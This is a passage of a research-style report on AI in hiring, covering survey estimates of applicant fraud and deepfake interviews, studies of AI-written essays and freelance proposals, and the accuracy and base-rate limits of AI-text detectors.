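Even if only one interview in 670 involved a deepfake, recruiters who had each held about 110 to 130 interviews would produce the 15% to 18% in the surveys. The surveys are therefore compatible with Enroly's count, but they do not confirm the 0.15%, because the number of interviews each recruiter had held is unknown and job applicants may behave differently from students. Impostors also cluster in certain jobs, so some recruiters meet many and others none, which makes the true average rate higher than the formula gives.

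The formula can also be used to estimate the rate of fraud from the share of managers who have encountered it. *The Hiring Hoax* (Patterson, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 managers by the background-check company Checkr, in which 35% said that someone other than the listed applicant had taken part in a virtual interview. If each manager had held 100 interviews, a rate of 0.4% per interview would be enough to produce that figure. If each had held 20, the rate would have to be about 2%. In the same survey, 31% reported interviewing someone with a fake identity, which implies a similar range.

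*Recruitment Realities 2026* (Sise, 2026) reports that in Checkr's next survey, of 1,000 business leaders in April 2026, 49% had made a job offer to someone who used AI to misrepresent their qualifications. Checkr summarises this as nearly half of companies having "unknowingly hired a fraudster", but not every offer leads to a hire. If each company had made 50 offers, a rate of about one bad offer in 75 would be enough to reach 49%. Only 7% of the same leaders named AI-driven fraud as their greatest hiring challenge.

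The figures for portfolios and references need similar caution, because they count people who have encountered a problem and not the share of applications affected. In the Software Finder survey, 51% of respondents had encountered AI-generated portfolios or work samples, 42% fake references, and 39% fake credentials or diplomas. If each person had looked at 100 portfolios, the 51% figure could arise even if fewer than one portfolio in a hundred was AI-generated. A year later, Resume Genius found 29% for portfolio projects and creative work. Neither question separates a designer who used AI openly from one who invented a client. Half of the employers Software Finder surveyed regard even an AI-generated résumé as fraud, according to Biometric Update.

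Recruiters also notice some kinds of misrepresentation more than others. The 219 recruiters in Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* most often mentioned fake references (51%), ahead of exaggerated CVs (35%), according to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*. In applicants' own admissions, however, exaggeration is more than twice as common as fake references. A fake reference is obvious once somebody calls the number, while writing "led" instead of "helped with" can go unnoticed for an entire career.

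In a study reported in Cawley's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (2026), 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI. This figure also counts recruiters, each of whom may have made the mistake only once, but it means that some of the "deepfakes" in the other surveys were real people with bad internet connections. Many surveys also count suspected fraud along with discovered fraud. Greenhouse's figure of 86% for candidate fraud in the past 12 months, for example, covers recruiters who "caught or suspected" it. Employers still act on such impressions. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a later Greenhouse survey had added a human interview.

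Among employers' reports of fraudulent applicants in general, the lowest figure comes from iHire, an online job board. In its 2026 survey, 23.6% of employers said they had received at least one fake or fraudulent applicant in the past year, Tilo (2026) reports in *Fraud hits employer-jobseeker trust in hiring, report finds*. A job board has some interest in its applicants looking genuine. By contrast, 73% of more than 350 HR staff told Equifax, which sells employment records for verification, that they had faced fabricated or misleading information from candidates. Equifax's question was broader, since it also covered inflated job titles.

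Even so, iHire's figure is hard to reconcile with Pindrop's. If 12% of applications everywhere came from fake identities, an employer that received just 20 applications would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. The two figures probably differ partly because employers miss fakes and partly because Pindrop's rate applies to a narrow part of the job market.

### Independent measurements

Academic researchers, who do not sell checks, have mostly measured AI writing, because they can run stored essays through a detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and, from 2023, signed a statement ruling out the use of generative AI. The researchers used the detector GPTZero, whose maker gave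 them free access, and counted only essays that it rated AI-written with high confidence.

Virtually no essays met that standard in the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had an effect. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one that did, including 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The share of essays is lower, because an applicant counts if any one of their five essays met the standard. GPTZero's category also includes applicants' own drafts that a chatbot has rewritten, which some would call heavy polishing. The programme forbade that too, and a cautious detector misses some AI text, so Isley and colleagues believe 56% understates the rule-breaking.

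*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) found much less at an American medical school in 2023–24, the first cycle after chatbots became widely available. The detector GPTZero flagged 12.3% of 1,000 personal statements as more likely than not to involve AI. It also flagged 2.7% of statements from 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. If the detector wrongly flags 2.7% of human essays and catches every AI-assisted one, the true share in 2023–24 was (12.3 − 2.7) / (100 − 2.7), or about 10%. If it misses some AI-assisted essays, the true share was higher.

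That comparison with earlier essays is essential because detectors can flag writing that involved no AI. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, used a different detector and counted a statement as AI-influenced if it scored below a perfect 100 for originality. They flagged 43 of 66 personal statements, or 65%, from a cycle that was already under way when ChatGPT came out. Two cycles later the share had fallen to 43.5%. AI use is unlikely to have been highest when almost nobody had the tool, so the 65% probably reflects the threshold more than actual AI use. The share of flagged letters of recommendation rose from 5.6% to 17.6%, which is more believable because it started low. Real referees presumably wrote those letters, with some help.

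The best measurement of exaggeration compares what applicants claim with what they can show. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applicants for a junior web-development job who completed a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI system. About 21% had listed at least one required skill, such as JavaScript, that the system found no sign of. In an audit of 720 other candidates, the figure was 21.6%. To test the system, an independent expert scored 60 recorded interviews and agreed with it on 96.1% of the skill ratings.

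The study is only partly independent, since two of its four authors have ties to micro1, which runs the interviewing platform. About three-quarters of those invited never finished the interview, and nobody knows how many of them had exaggerated. A nervous candidate can also fail to show a skill they have. But the 21% covers only cases where the interview found no evidence of a claimed skill, so it leaves out people who called themselves experts and turned out to be beginners.

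No comparable academic count exists for forged degrees, invented portfolios or people who stand in for applicants at interviews. Researchers can rerun old essays through software, but to find a stand-in they would have to work out who attended the interview.

### One profile in four by 2028

The most repeated figure is Gartner's forecast that by 2028 "one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake". Its press release doesn't define "fake", describe a method, or give a current rate for comparison. The full report, dated 8 April 2025, is available to Gartner's clients and to anyone who fills in a contact form on a Greenhouse page, which also advertises Greenhouse's own fraud-detection tool.

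Some reports have changed the wording of Gartner's forecast. Ascott (2025), in *AI Deepfake Scammers Infiltrating The Hiring Processes At Alarming Rates, Gartner Reports*, describes one in four "job candidates" as fake because of AI manipulation. Personnel Today wrote that Gartner "found" that one in four profiles will be fake, which makes the forecast sound like a measurement.

Whether the one-in-four forecast is plausible depends on what counts as fake. If a single false statement is enough, the share may have passed one in four already, since 21.5% of job seekers told resume.io they had lied and far more told GCheck they had exaggerated. If AI-written text counts, Gartner's own survey found that 21% of candidates had already generated résumé text with AI in late 2024. The alarming kind of fake is a candidate who does not exist or is someone else, and the available counts of these are around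 1% of student interviews and 12% of applications to one developer job.

Even the alarming reading could come true without much change in how people behave, because one person can submit many profiles. If one operative sent 7,600 applications and about 450 honest job seekers sent 50 each, the operative would account for a quarter of the total. The fake share of profiles can therefore be a hundred or more times the fake share of candidates. Gartner has not said publicly what it would count, so nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether it was right.

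### A range for each degree

The evidence supports the following ranges, which are rough and rest on different populations.

| Degree | Low end | High end | Supported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing with AI | Gartner: 39% used AI in an application, late 2024 | Greenhouse: 74% of American job seekers use AI, 2025 | 40–75% of applicants |
| Exaggeration | Aka and colleagues: 21% listed a required skill they could not show | GCheck: 61% admit exaggerating expertise | 20–60% of applicants |
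| Undisclosed help with essays, where rules forbid AI | Spies and colleagues: about 10% of essays in 2023–24, after correction | Isley and colleagues: 56% of applicants in 2025 | 10–55%, and rising |
| Fabrication of qualifications | Times Higher Education: forgeries in about 1.6% of checks | The same checks: fraud of any kind in just over 4% | 2–4% of checked applications |
| Impersonation | The PIE News: deepfakes in 0.15% of student interviews | The same interviews: deception of any kind in 1.3% | 0.2–1% of interviews, and perhaps 10% of applications for some remote software jobs |

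The range for fabrication leaves out the 25% of GCheck's respondents who admitted claiming a qualification they had not earned. That is six times the rate Qualification Check finds. Both figures can be right only if most such claims never reach a checker or employers ask for proof far less often than universities do. The second explanation is quite likely. There is no count of invented portfolios, and the surveys are consistent with any rate from 1% to 28%.

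The rate of undisclosed help in live interviews is almost as uncertain. The Interview Guys report that 38.5% of candidates were flagged for cheating with AI across 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. A flag is only a suspicion, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the tool that raised it.

The fraud rate an employer assumes within these ranges greatly affects the share of flagged applicants who are impostors. With the earlier check, which catches every impostor and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, about three-quarters of the people flagged are impostors at Pindrop's rate of 12%. At Enroly's deepfake rate of 0.15%, only about 3% are.

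## What hiring loses when written applications become cheap

Chatbot-written applications can make hiring worse even when every applicant is honest. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from freelance platforms, which record every application, who won the job and how the client rated the work.

### What a good proposal used to show

The economists Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. An employer who needs a website repaired, for example, posts a description and a budget, and workers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. The platform lists the applications in an order based mostly on workers' past records, and the employer hires one applicant or nobody. Galdin and Silbert obtained the platform's internal data on 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 and the 2.7 million applications for them. The data run from January 2021 to July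 2024, so they cover the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, they used an AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got no points for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

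The economists used click data to measure effort as the time between a worker opening the job post and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average, and their proposals averaged 89 words. About 30% of applications have no usable time measurement, partly because some workers read the posts through software that doesn't record clicks.

Employers valued even these brief efforts. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better (about three points on the scale) gave a bidder the same advantage as bidding $25.67 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers valued the tailoring. When Galdin and Silbert separated the questions about tailoring from those about general writing quality, the value employers placed on general writing quality was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

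A well-tailored proposal doesn't help repair a website, so employers must have learned something about the worker from it. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even among proposals by the same person. Among workers who won the job, those who had spent longer on the proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring also predicted a five-star rating, but the association shrank by 41% once the economists controlled for time spent, and it became insignificant when they used a refined measure of effort. Employers who chose tailored proposals were in effect choosing more diligent workers.

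### What changed after ChatGPT

In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile in one click. Employers can't see who used it. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, more than double the earlier average for all proposals. The table compares the market before ChatGPT with the market from late March 2024, when both ChatGPT and the tool were well established.

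| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score of a proposal (0–18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a platform reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |

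Employers noticed quickly. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on a proposal raised the chance of being hired by 30–40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform launched its tool.

Employers were right to care less about tailoring, because in the later period a tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star job. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an association even half as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, so conscientious workers had not disappeared. But employers could no longer identify them by how tailored their proposals were, because among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. Presumably the tool's draft already repeated most of the details in the job post, and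 editing could only remove some of them.

The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so similarity between proposals doesn't seem to explain the change. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, and still gave the tailored one an advantage worth $15, although tailoring no longer predicted better work. Some may have kept a habit that used to work, or they may value something that star ratings don't capture.

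### A model of the market

Before-and-after comparisons can't isolate the effect of losing the signal from written applications, because other things changed at the same time. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29. AI may also have changed which jobs people post and how well workers do them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, estimated it using only data from before ChatGPT, and then removed the signal from the model. The model adds prices and chance to Spence's argument that a signal works when it is harder for weaker candidates to send.

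1. **Effort.** A worker who finds a job post knows two things that the employer does not: her ability *a*, and her cost *c*, which is the least she would accept for the job. She decides how much effort *e* to put into the proposal. Effort costs her *e*²/(2 exp(*a*)), so it is cheaper for abler workers, and she bears the cost whether or not she wins.
2. **Noisy signal.** More effort produces a better-tailored proposal on average, with diminishing returns and some luck. Ability improves the proposal only by making effort cheaper.
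3. **Bid.** She also names a price *b*. If *P* is her chance of winning, which rises with effort and falls with the bid, she chooses *b* and *e* to maximise *P* × (*b* − *c*) − *e*²/(2 exp(*a*)).
4. **Employer's belief.** The employer reads some of the applications. He sees the bid, the proposal and facts such as country and reputation, but not effort or ability. He estimates ability from the average for similar workers who send proposals that good.
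5. **Choice.** He hires the worker who offers the best combination of estimated ability, price and visible characteristics, allowing for personal taste, or hires nobody.

In equilibrium the employer's estimates are right on average, and no worker could gain by choosing a different bid or effort.

Nobody can observe ability or cost, so the economists worked them out from workers' choices. Suppose a worker bids $140 and has a 4% chance of winning, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.04 percentage points. If her cost is $40, her expected gain is 4% of $100, or $4. Bidding $141 would give her 3.96% of $101 and bidding $139 would give her 4.04% of $99, both slightly less than $4. So $140 is the best bid for someone whose cost is $40, and the economists infer that hers is $40.

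The model estimates ability in the same way. If one more minute on the proposal would raise a worker's chance of being hired by half a percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents to her. If she stops there, the effort of another minute must cost her about 50 cents. If another worker in the same position continues for three more minutes, each minute must cost her less, so the model assigns her a higher ability.

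"Ability" in the model therefore means whatever makes a worker willing to spend time on a proposal and also makes employers want to hire her. A worker with a free afternoon would look more able than one with two children at home. The link between effort and five-star ratings suggests that the measure also captures real quality, but nobody tested these workers' coding skills.

Employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, a large difference for jobs worth at most $250. Visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Proposals predicted ability much better, with a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the worker's ability. Workers with higher ability also tended to have higher costs, though the correlation was only 0.19.

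### Hiring without the signal

In the simulation, writing a proposal takes no effort, so proposals carry no information and workers compete on price. Employers can judge a worker's ability only from the average for workers with similar visible characteristics. They hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the simulated market where proposals are informative, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs do worst. Their chance of being hired falls 24% because a good proposal no longer makes up for their price. The chance rises 39% for the least able workers with the highest costs, though from a very low base.

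Average winning bids fall by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68, and the share of jobs that lead to a hire falls slightly. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus (what they earn beyond their costs), even after counting the time they save on proposals.

Employers end up less than 1% better off. They hire less able people but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Dozens of workers compete for each job, so when they can no longer compete on quality they cut their prices, and most of the loss falls on them. Total surplus, for workers and employers together, falls by only 1%, but it goes to different people.

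That result may not hold for other employers. Every employer in the model values ability equally, and none of the jobs is worth more than $250. A company hiring someone to run its payroll system could lose far more from a bad choice than it saved on the salary.

The 19% and 14% are also simulated, and nobody has observed changes of that size in actual hiring. The model assumes that chatbots only removed the effort of writing, and that employers adopted no new checks. In the real market, a tailored proposal kept more than half its value. The average winning bid there did fall from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, but bids in general fell by about as much, and twice as many people were competing. The simulation is best read as an estimate of what proposals used to contribute.

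### The platform's own writing tool

Cui and colleagues studied the same platform's writing tool in the months after its launch, using 5.5 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by counting shared keywords, with more weight on rarer words, so the results don't depend on an AI model's judgement. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, which gave the researchers a comparison group. About 62% of eligible workers tried it, and it wrote 17% of all proposals.

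Using the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The benefit of having access faded after two months. Tailoring improved most among workers who had tailored least before. A worker one standard deviation above average at tailoring improved an estimated 27% less than an average one.

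At the same time, the association between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 51%, and the association with job offers fell by 79%. The share of jobs for which employers contacted or hired someone didn't change, so the tool's users must have gained partly at the expense of other applicants. That part of the gain disappears once every applicant has the tool.

A small model in the paper shows why employers undervalue applicants who write their own letters. Suppose that letter quality and productivity both average zero, and that productivity and luck each account for half the variation in letters. An employer who reads a letter of quality 2 should expect the writer's productivity to be 1. Then a tool adds 1 point to the letters of half the applicants. Better letters are more likely to have had help, and the chance for a letter of quality 2 is 68%. The employer subtracts 0.68 for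 the probable help, halves the remaining 1.32, and expects a productivity of 0.66. Someone who wrote that letter unaided still has an expected productivity of 1, but the employer now expects only 0.66.

Employers gave more weight to evidence that AI could not write. The association between callbacks and workers' review scores, the platform's summary of their past ratings, rose by about 5% after the tool's launch. Galdin and Silbert's figures in the table show a much larger change in the same direction. This shift helps established workers and hurts newcomers, who have no reviews and could compete only through what they wrote.

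Workers submitted more than three-quarters of AI-written proposals within a minute of generating them, but effort was still linked to offers. When the same worker spent three and a half minutes longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.6%. The editing may not have caused the offers, since workers may edit more when a job suits them. But Galdin and Silbert found that extra time on an AI draft lowered its tailoring score, so employers evidently responded to something that measures of tailoring miss.

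### Less weight on the worker, more on the price

Easier writing can't explain everything that has happened on these platforms. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on Upwork, a rival platform, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Their model predicted how many contracts each worker would win in a quarter from four parts of the worker's profile: self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. They calculated each part's share of the prediction by adding it to every combination of the others and averaging the change.

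The two researchers then compared types of work by how much a language model could speed them up. After ChatGPT, the three parts about the worker's skills and record counted for 7.8% less in the most exposed work, such as translation, than in unexposed work, and price counted for 1.1% more. In the last year of the data, the gaps had widened to 10.1% and 1.8%.

Some of the 7.8% is arithmetic. The four parts have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7%, so the total of the parts had to fall by about as much. The informative result is that price rose while the other three fell by similar amounts. If employers had only stopped trusting what applicants wrote about themselves, degrees and client ratings should have mattered as much as before.

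Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to bring weaker workers' output closer to that of stronger ones, and so see less reason to pay for a strong record. In support of this, workers with strong records won more contracts than those with weak ones, but their lead narrowed by an extra 6% in the work most exposed to AI. Demand also shifted from expensive workers to cheaper ones, though this was statistically clear only in the last year.

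The decline in the value of reputation seems to contradict the growing weight of review scores on Freelancer.com. However, the Freelancer.com studies look at how employers chose among applicants for one job, whereas Siddiq and Zhang look at how demand spread across a whole platform. The Freelancer.com data also end in 2023 and 2024, before the largest changes on Upwork. Siddiq and Zhang could not see proposals, and they took worker profiles from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they missed workers who had closed their accounts. If they are right, better ways of checking applicants will restore only part of what strong workers have lost, because some clients now care less about who does the work.

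### When clearer writing helps

Help with writing can also improve hiring. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. A random group was offered software that found errors in their résumés and suggested corrections. Their résumés contained fewer mistakes, with the largest improvement among the weakest writers, and employers hired more of them. The study found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the results.

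If spelling mistakes had been a sign of poor work, the software would have hidden that sign, and employers should have been disappointed with some of the people they hired. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mistakes mostly made applicants harder to judge. It took place in 2021, before chatbots, and the software could only correct what a jobseeker had written. Because only some jobseekers had the software, the experiment can't show whether total hires would rise if everyone had it.

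The results from Freelancer.com are more consistent with this than they first appear. Employers there paid for tailoring but gave no measurable weight to general writing quality. They therefore lose a signal they relied on when a tool writes the tailored part of an application, but not when software only corrects the grammar.

If a programmer with ten years' experience writes poor English, an employer may not be able to tell from her résumé what she has built. Correcting the English makes her experience clearer, and every fact still comes from her. But if a chatbot then adds a paragraph on how she would approach the job, it seems to show that she has studied the job, even if she hasn't. For writing jobs such as copywriting, even corrections hide how well the applicant writes.

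Competition also affects whether applicants write to inform or to persuade, a distinction Galdin and Silbert draw. Where jobs are plentiful, workers might use a chatbot to explain which jobs suit them, and both workers and employers would gain. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so every applicant has a reason to send the most persuasive proposal possible.

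### Cover letters for four Dutch employers

Applicants for most full-time jobs write longer letters than freelancers do, and they have no star ratings. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied such applications in a 2024 experiment with 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands. Each student had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers trained a random group to use ChatGPT for ten minutes and then gave them access to it, while blocking it for everyone else. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

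The letters written with ChatGPT scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would invite the writers to an interview. They cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and ChatGPT improved neither. It polished introductions and conclusions but changed the section on motivation little, even though students repeatedly asked for help with it. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

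These students were writing in the language of their degree courses. Without ChatGPT their error rate was 2.8%, compared with 8.0% among the jobseekers in the résumé experiment, so they had less to gain from corrections. They also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A chatbot that can interview a student about their reasons and write those up well might improve the section that mattered to recruiters. The finding that AI did not change who got an interview may therefore be out of date.

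They also used a model of how workers and firms match to estimate that AI-assisted letters could reduce the labour market's efficiency by up to 0.8%. That is close to the 1% in the Freelancer.com simulation, although the two models are very different. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, measured the effect on evaluators' judgement more directly, in an experiment with job applications and start-up pitches. AI assistance made employers and investors less accurate at identifying the better candidates.

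Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the student letters to 401 recruiters from Prolific, an online research panel, according to the study's registration, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (Abbas Nejad, 2024). They told some recruiters exactly which letters had involved AI, and told others only that some had. Knowing which letters had involved AI made little difference to the grades of weak and middling letters. But recruiters who knew that no AI had been involved gave higher grades to the best letters written without it, and gave their writers a better chance of an interview. When recruiters had to guess which letters had involved AI, they did no better than chance.

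## Detecting generated text, forged documents and altered faces

AI-text detectors, which label a passage as human or AI-written, are much better than those recruiters at recognising AI writing. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text written entirely by a person. They are much less useful when a person and a chatbot have both worked on a text, which is now common in applications.

### What a text detector measures

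A chatbot runs on a language model, which gives a probability to every word that might come next. A detector can run a passage through such a model to measure how predictable it is. One measure is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words actually used. If each word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20, and more predictable text has a lower perplexity. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity, but so does the writing of people who keep to common phrases.

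Other detectors are classifiers, trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies through a passage. Pangram's maker also looks for human passages that the software wrongly flags as AI, and trains it on those.

Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what share of human texts it is willing to flag, then set the threshold to meet that cap. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

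### Accuracy on unedited text

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 192 résumés, and on matching versions written by four AI models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the real résumés, and Originality.ai flagged about 0.1%. All three caught every AI-written résumé. The fourth detector, the open-source classifier RoBERTa, flagged 69% of the real résumés. Short texts were harder to classify. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of product reviews, which averaged about 80 words, roughly the length of a short answer on an application form.

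The two economists set each threshold where it worked best on those same passages, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they are. The résumé sample is also small. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of résumés would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of wrongly flagging none of the 192.

Pangram also produced very few false positives in larger tests. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) and 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

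Misses are far more common. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages by three leading AI models. When the models were given an instruction of only a few words, the detectors caught almost all the passages. When the models were given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Applicants may already be doing something similar. *Öğrenciler, Başvurularda Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Devam Ediyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report on American admissions, cites a college adviser who says that students train chatbots to match their own style.

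In the test on scientific abstracts, Pangram labelled 27% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45% in the health sciences as fully human. The rate also changed between versions of the same chatbot, so a detector that did well in a past test may do worse on applications written with a newer version. A "fully human" result is therefore weak evidence that an applicant wrote without AI.

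### Text that a chatbot has edited

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a chatbot rewrite research abstracts published in 2013–15 to improve the prose. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The prompt did not limit the chatbot to grammar, so these rates may not apply to someone who only had commas corrected. But *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a test on 14,700 samples, found that detectors often flagged even minimally polished text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Alobaid and Alotaibi, 2025) found that the best commercial detector's accuracy on human-written articles fell from 92% to 12% after certain AI models had slightly polished them.

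A detector reacts to traces that a model leaves in the wording, which don't show whose ideas the text contains, so it cannot reliably separate polishing from undisclosed help. Suppose an employer allows polishing but forbids chatbot-written letters. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 write without a chatbot, 400 use one to polish and 100 have one write the letter. If a detector flags half of the polished letters, 95 of the chatbot-written ones and no others, 200 of the 295 flagged applicants followed the rules. The detector may also miss determined cheats, because software that rewrites text to escape detection defeated both detectors that Karr and colleagues tested.

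### Second-language writers

In a well-known 2023 study, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays on average, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (2026). The likely reason is that detectors treat predictable text (low perplexity) as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that false flags became much rarer when the researchers had ChatGPT enhance the students' word choices.

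Later results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the detectors that relied on simple word statistics did worst. After a professional editor corrected the same manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The researchers did not test commercial products, and one of the three works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

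Isley and colleagues tested commercial detectors on essays that master's applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants and Pangram from 0.3%, though each applicant had submitted five essays, so the software had five chances to make a mistake. These rates count only the clearest verdicts. When the researchers also counted low-confidence and "mixed" verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

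Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the detector made more mistakes on international applicants or on people who had taken an English test. The detector made so few errors that the study could have missed a modest difference, but a gap like the one from 2023 would have been obvious. Bias may still be a risk in short answers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Before that paper, the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI was only anecdotal.

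### How much a flag proves

The chance that a flagged applicant is really a fraud depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's error rates.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer and 0.15% of them are fraudulent, the rate at which Enroly found deepfakes in student interviews. A detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants will flag about 13 of the 15 frauds and about 100 honest people, so roughly seven in eight of those flagged are honest. If 5% of applicants are fraudulent, the same detector will flag 450 frauds and 95 honest people.

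| Share of applicants who are fraudulent | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 13 | 100 | 12% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

A shortcut for calculating the last column is to divide the share of frauds caught by the share of honest people flagged, here 90% by 1%, which gives 90. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by that number. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 90:19, which is a probability of 83%.

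An institution can also run the calculation backwards to find how common impostors must be before a flag alone justifies rejection. Suppose it would reject someone only if it expected to be right at least 19 times in 20. The odds after the flag must then be at least 19 to 1. Since the flag multiplies the odds by 90, the odds before it must be at least 19 to 90, a base rate of about 17%. Impostors are far rarer than that among most employers' applicants, so for those employers a flag from such a detector justifies only a further check.

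A second check needn't cost much, because at a base rate of 0.15% the employer follows up on only about 113 of the 10,000 applicants. If the follow-up has the same error rates as the detector and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, about 12 frauds and one honest person will fail both. Asking the applicant to explain the work is a better follow-up than running a second text detector, because the same phrasing may mislead both detectors.

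AI-written essays are a different case because they are so common. GPTZero flagged 560 of every 1,000 master's applicants in 2025. If it wrongly flags 0.8% of honest applicants, at most about 8 of those 560 wrote all their essays themselves. The programme forbade AI rewriting as well as AI drafting, so a flag was strong evidence that the applicant had broken a rule. Rejecting a flagged applicant could be defensible if they first had a chance to produce drafts. At a university that allows AI polishing, the same flag would be weak evidence of a violation.

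The accused person's chance to reply is important even when the detector is probably right. A plagiarism checker can show the copied source, so the person can examine it and dispute the match. An AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, with no source to check them against.

### Essays in the admissions office

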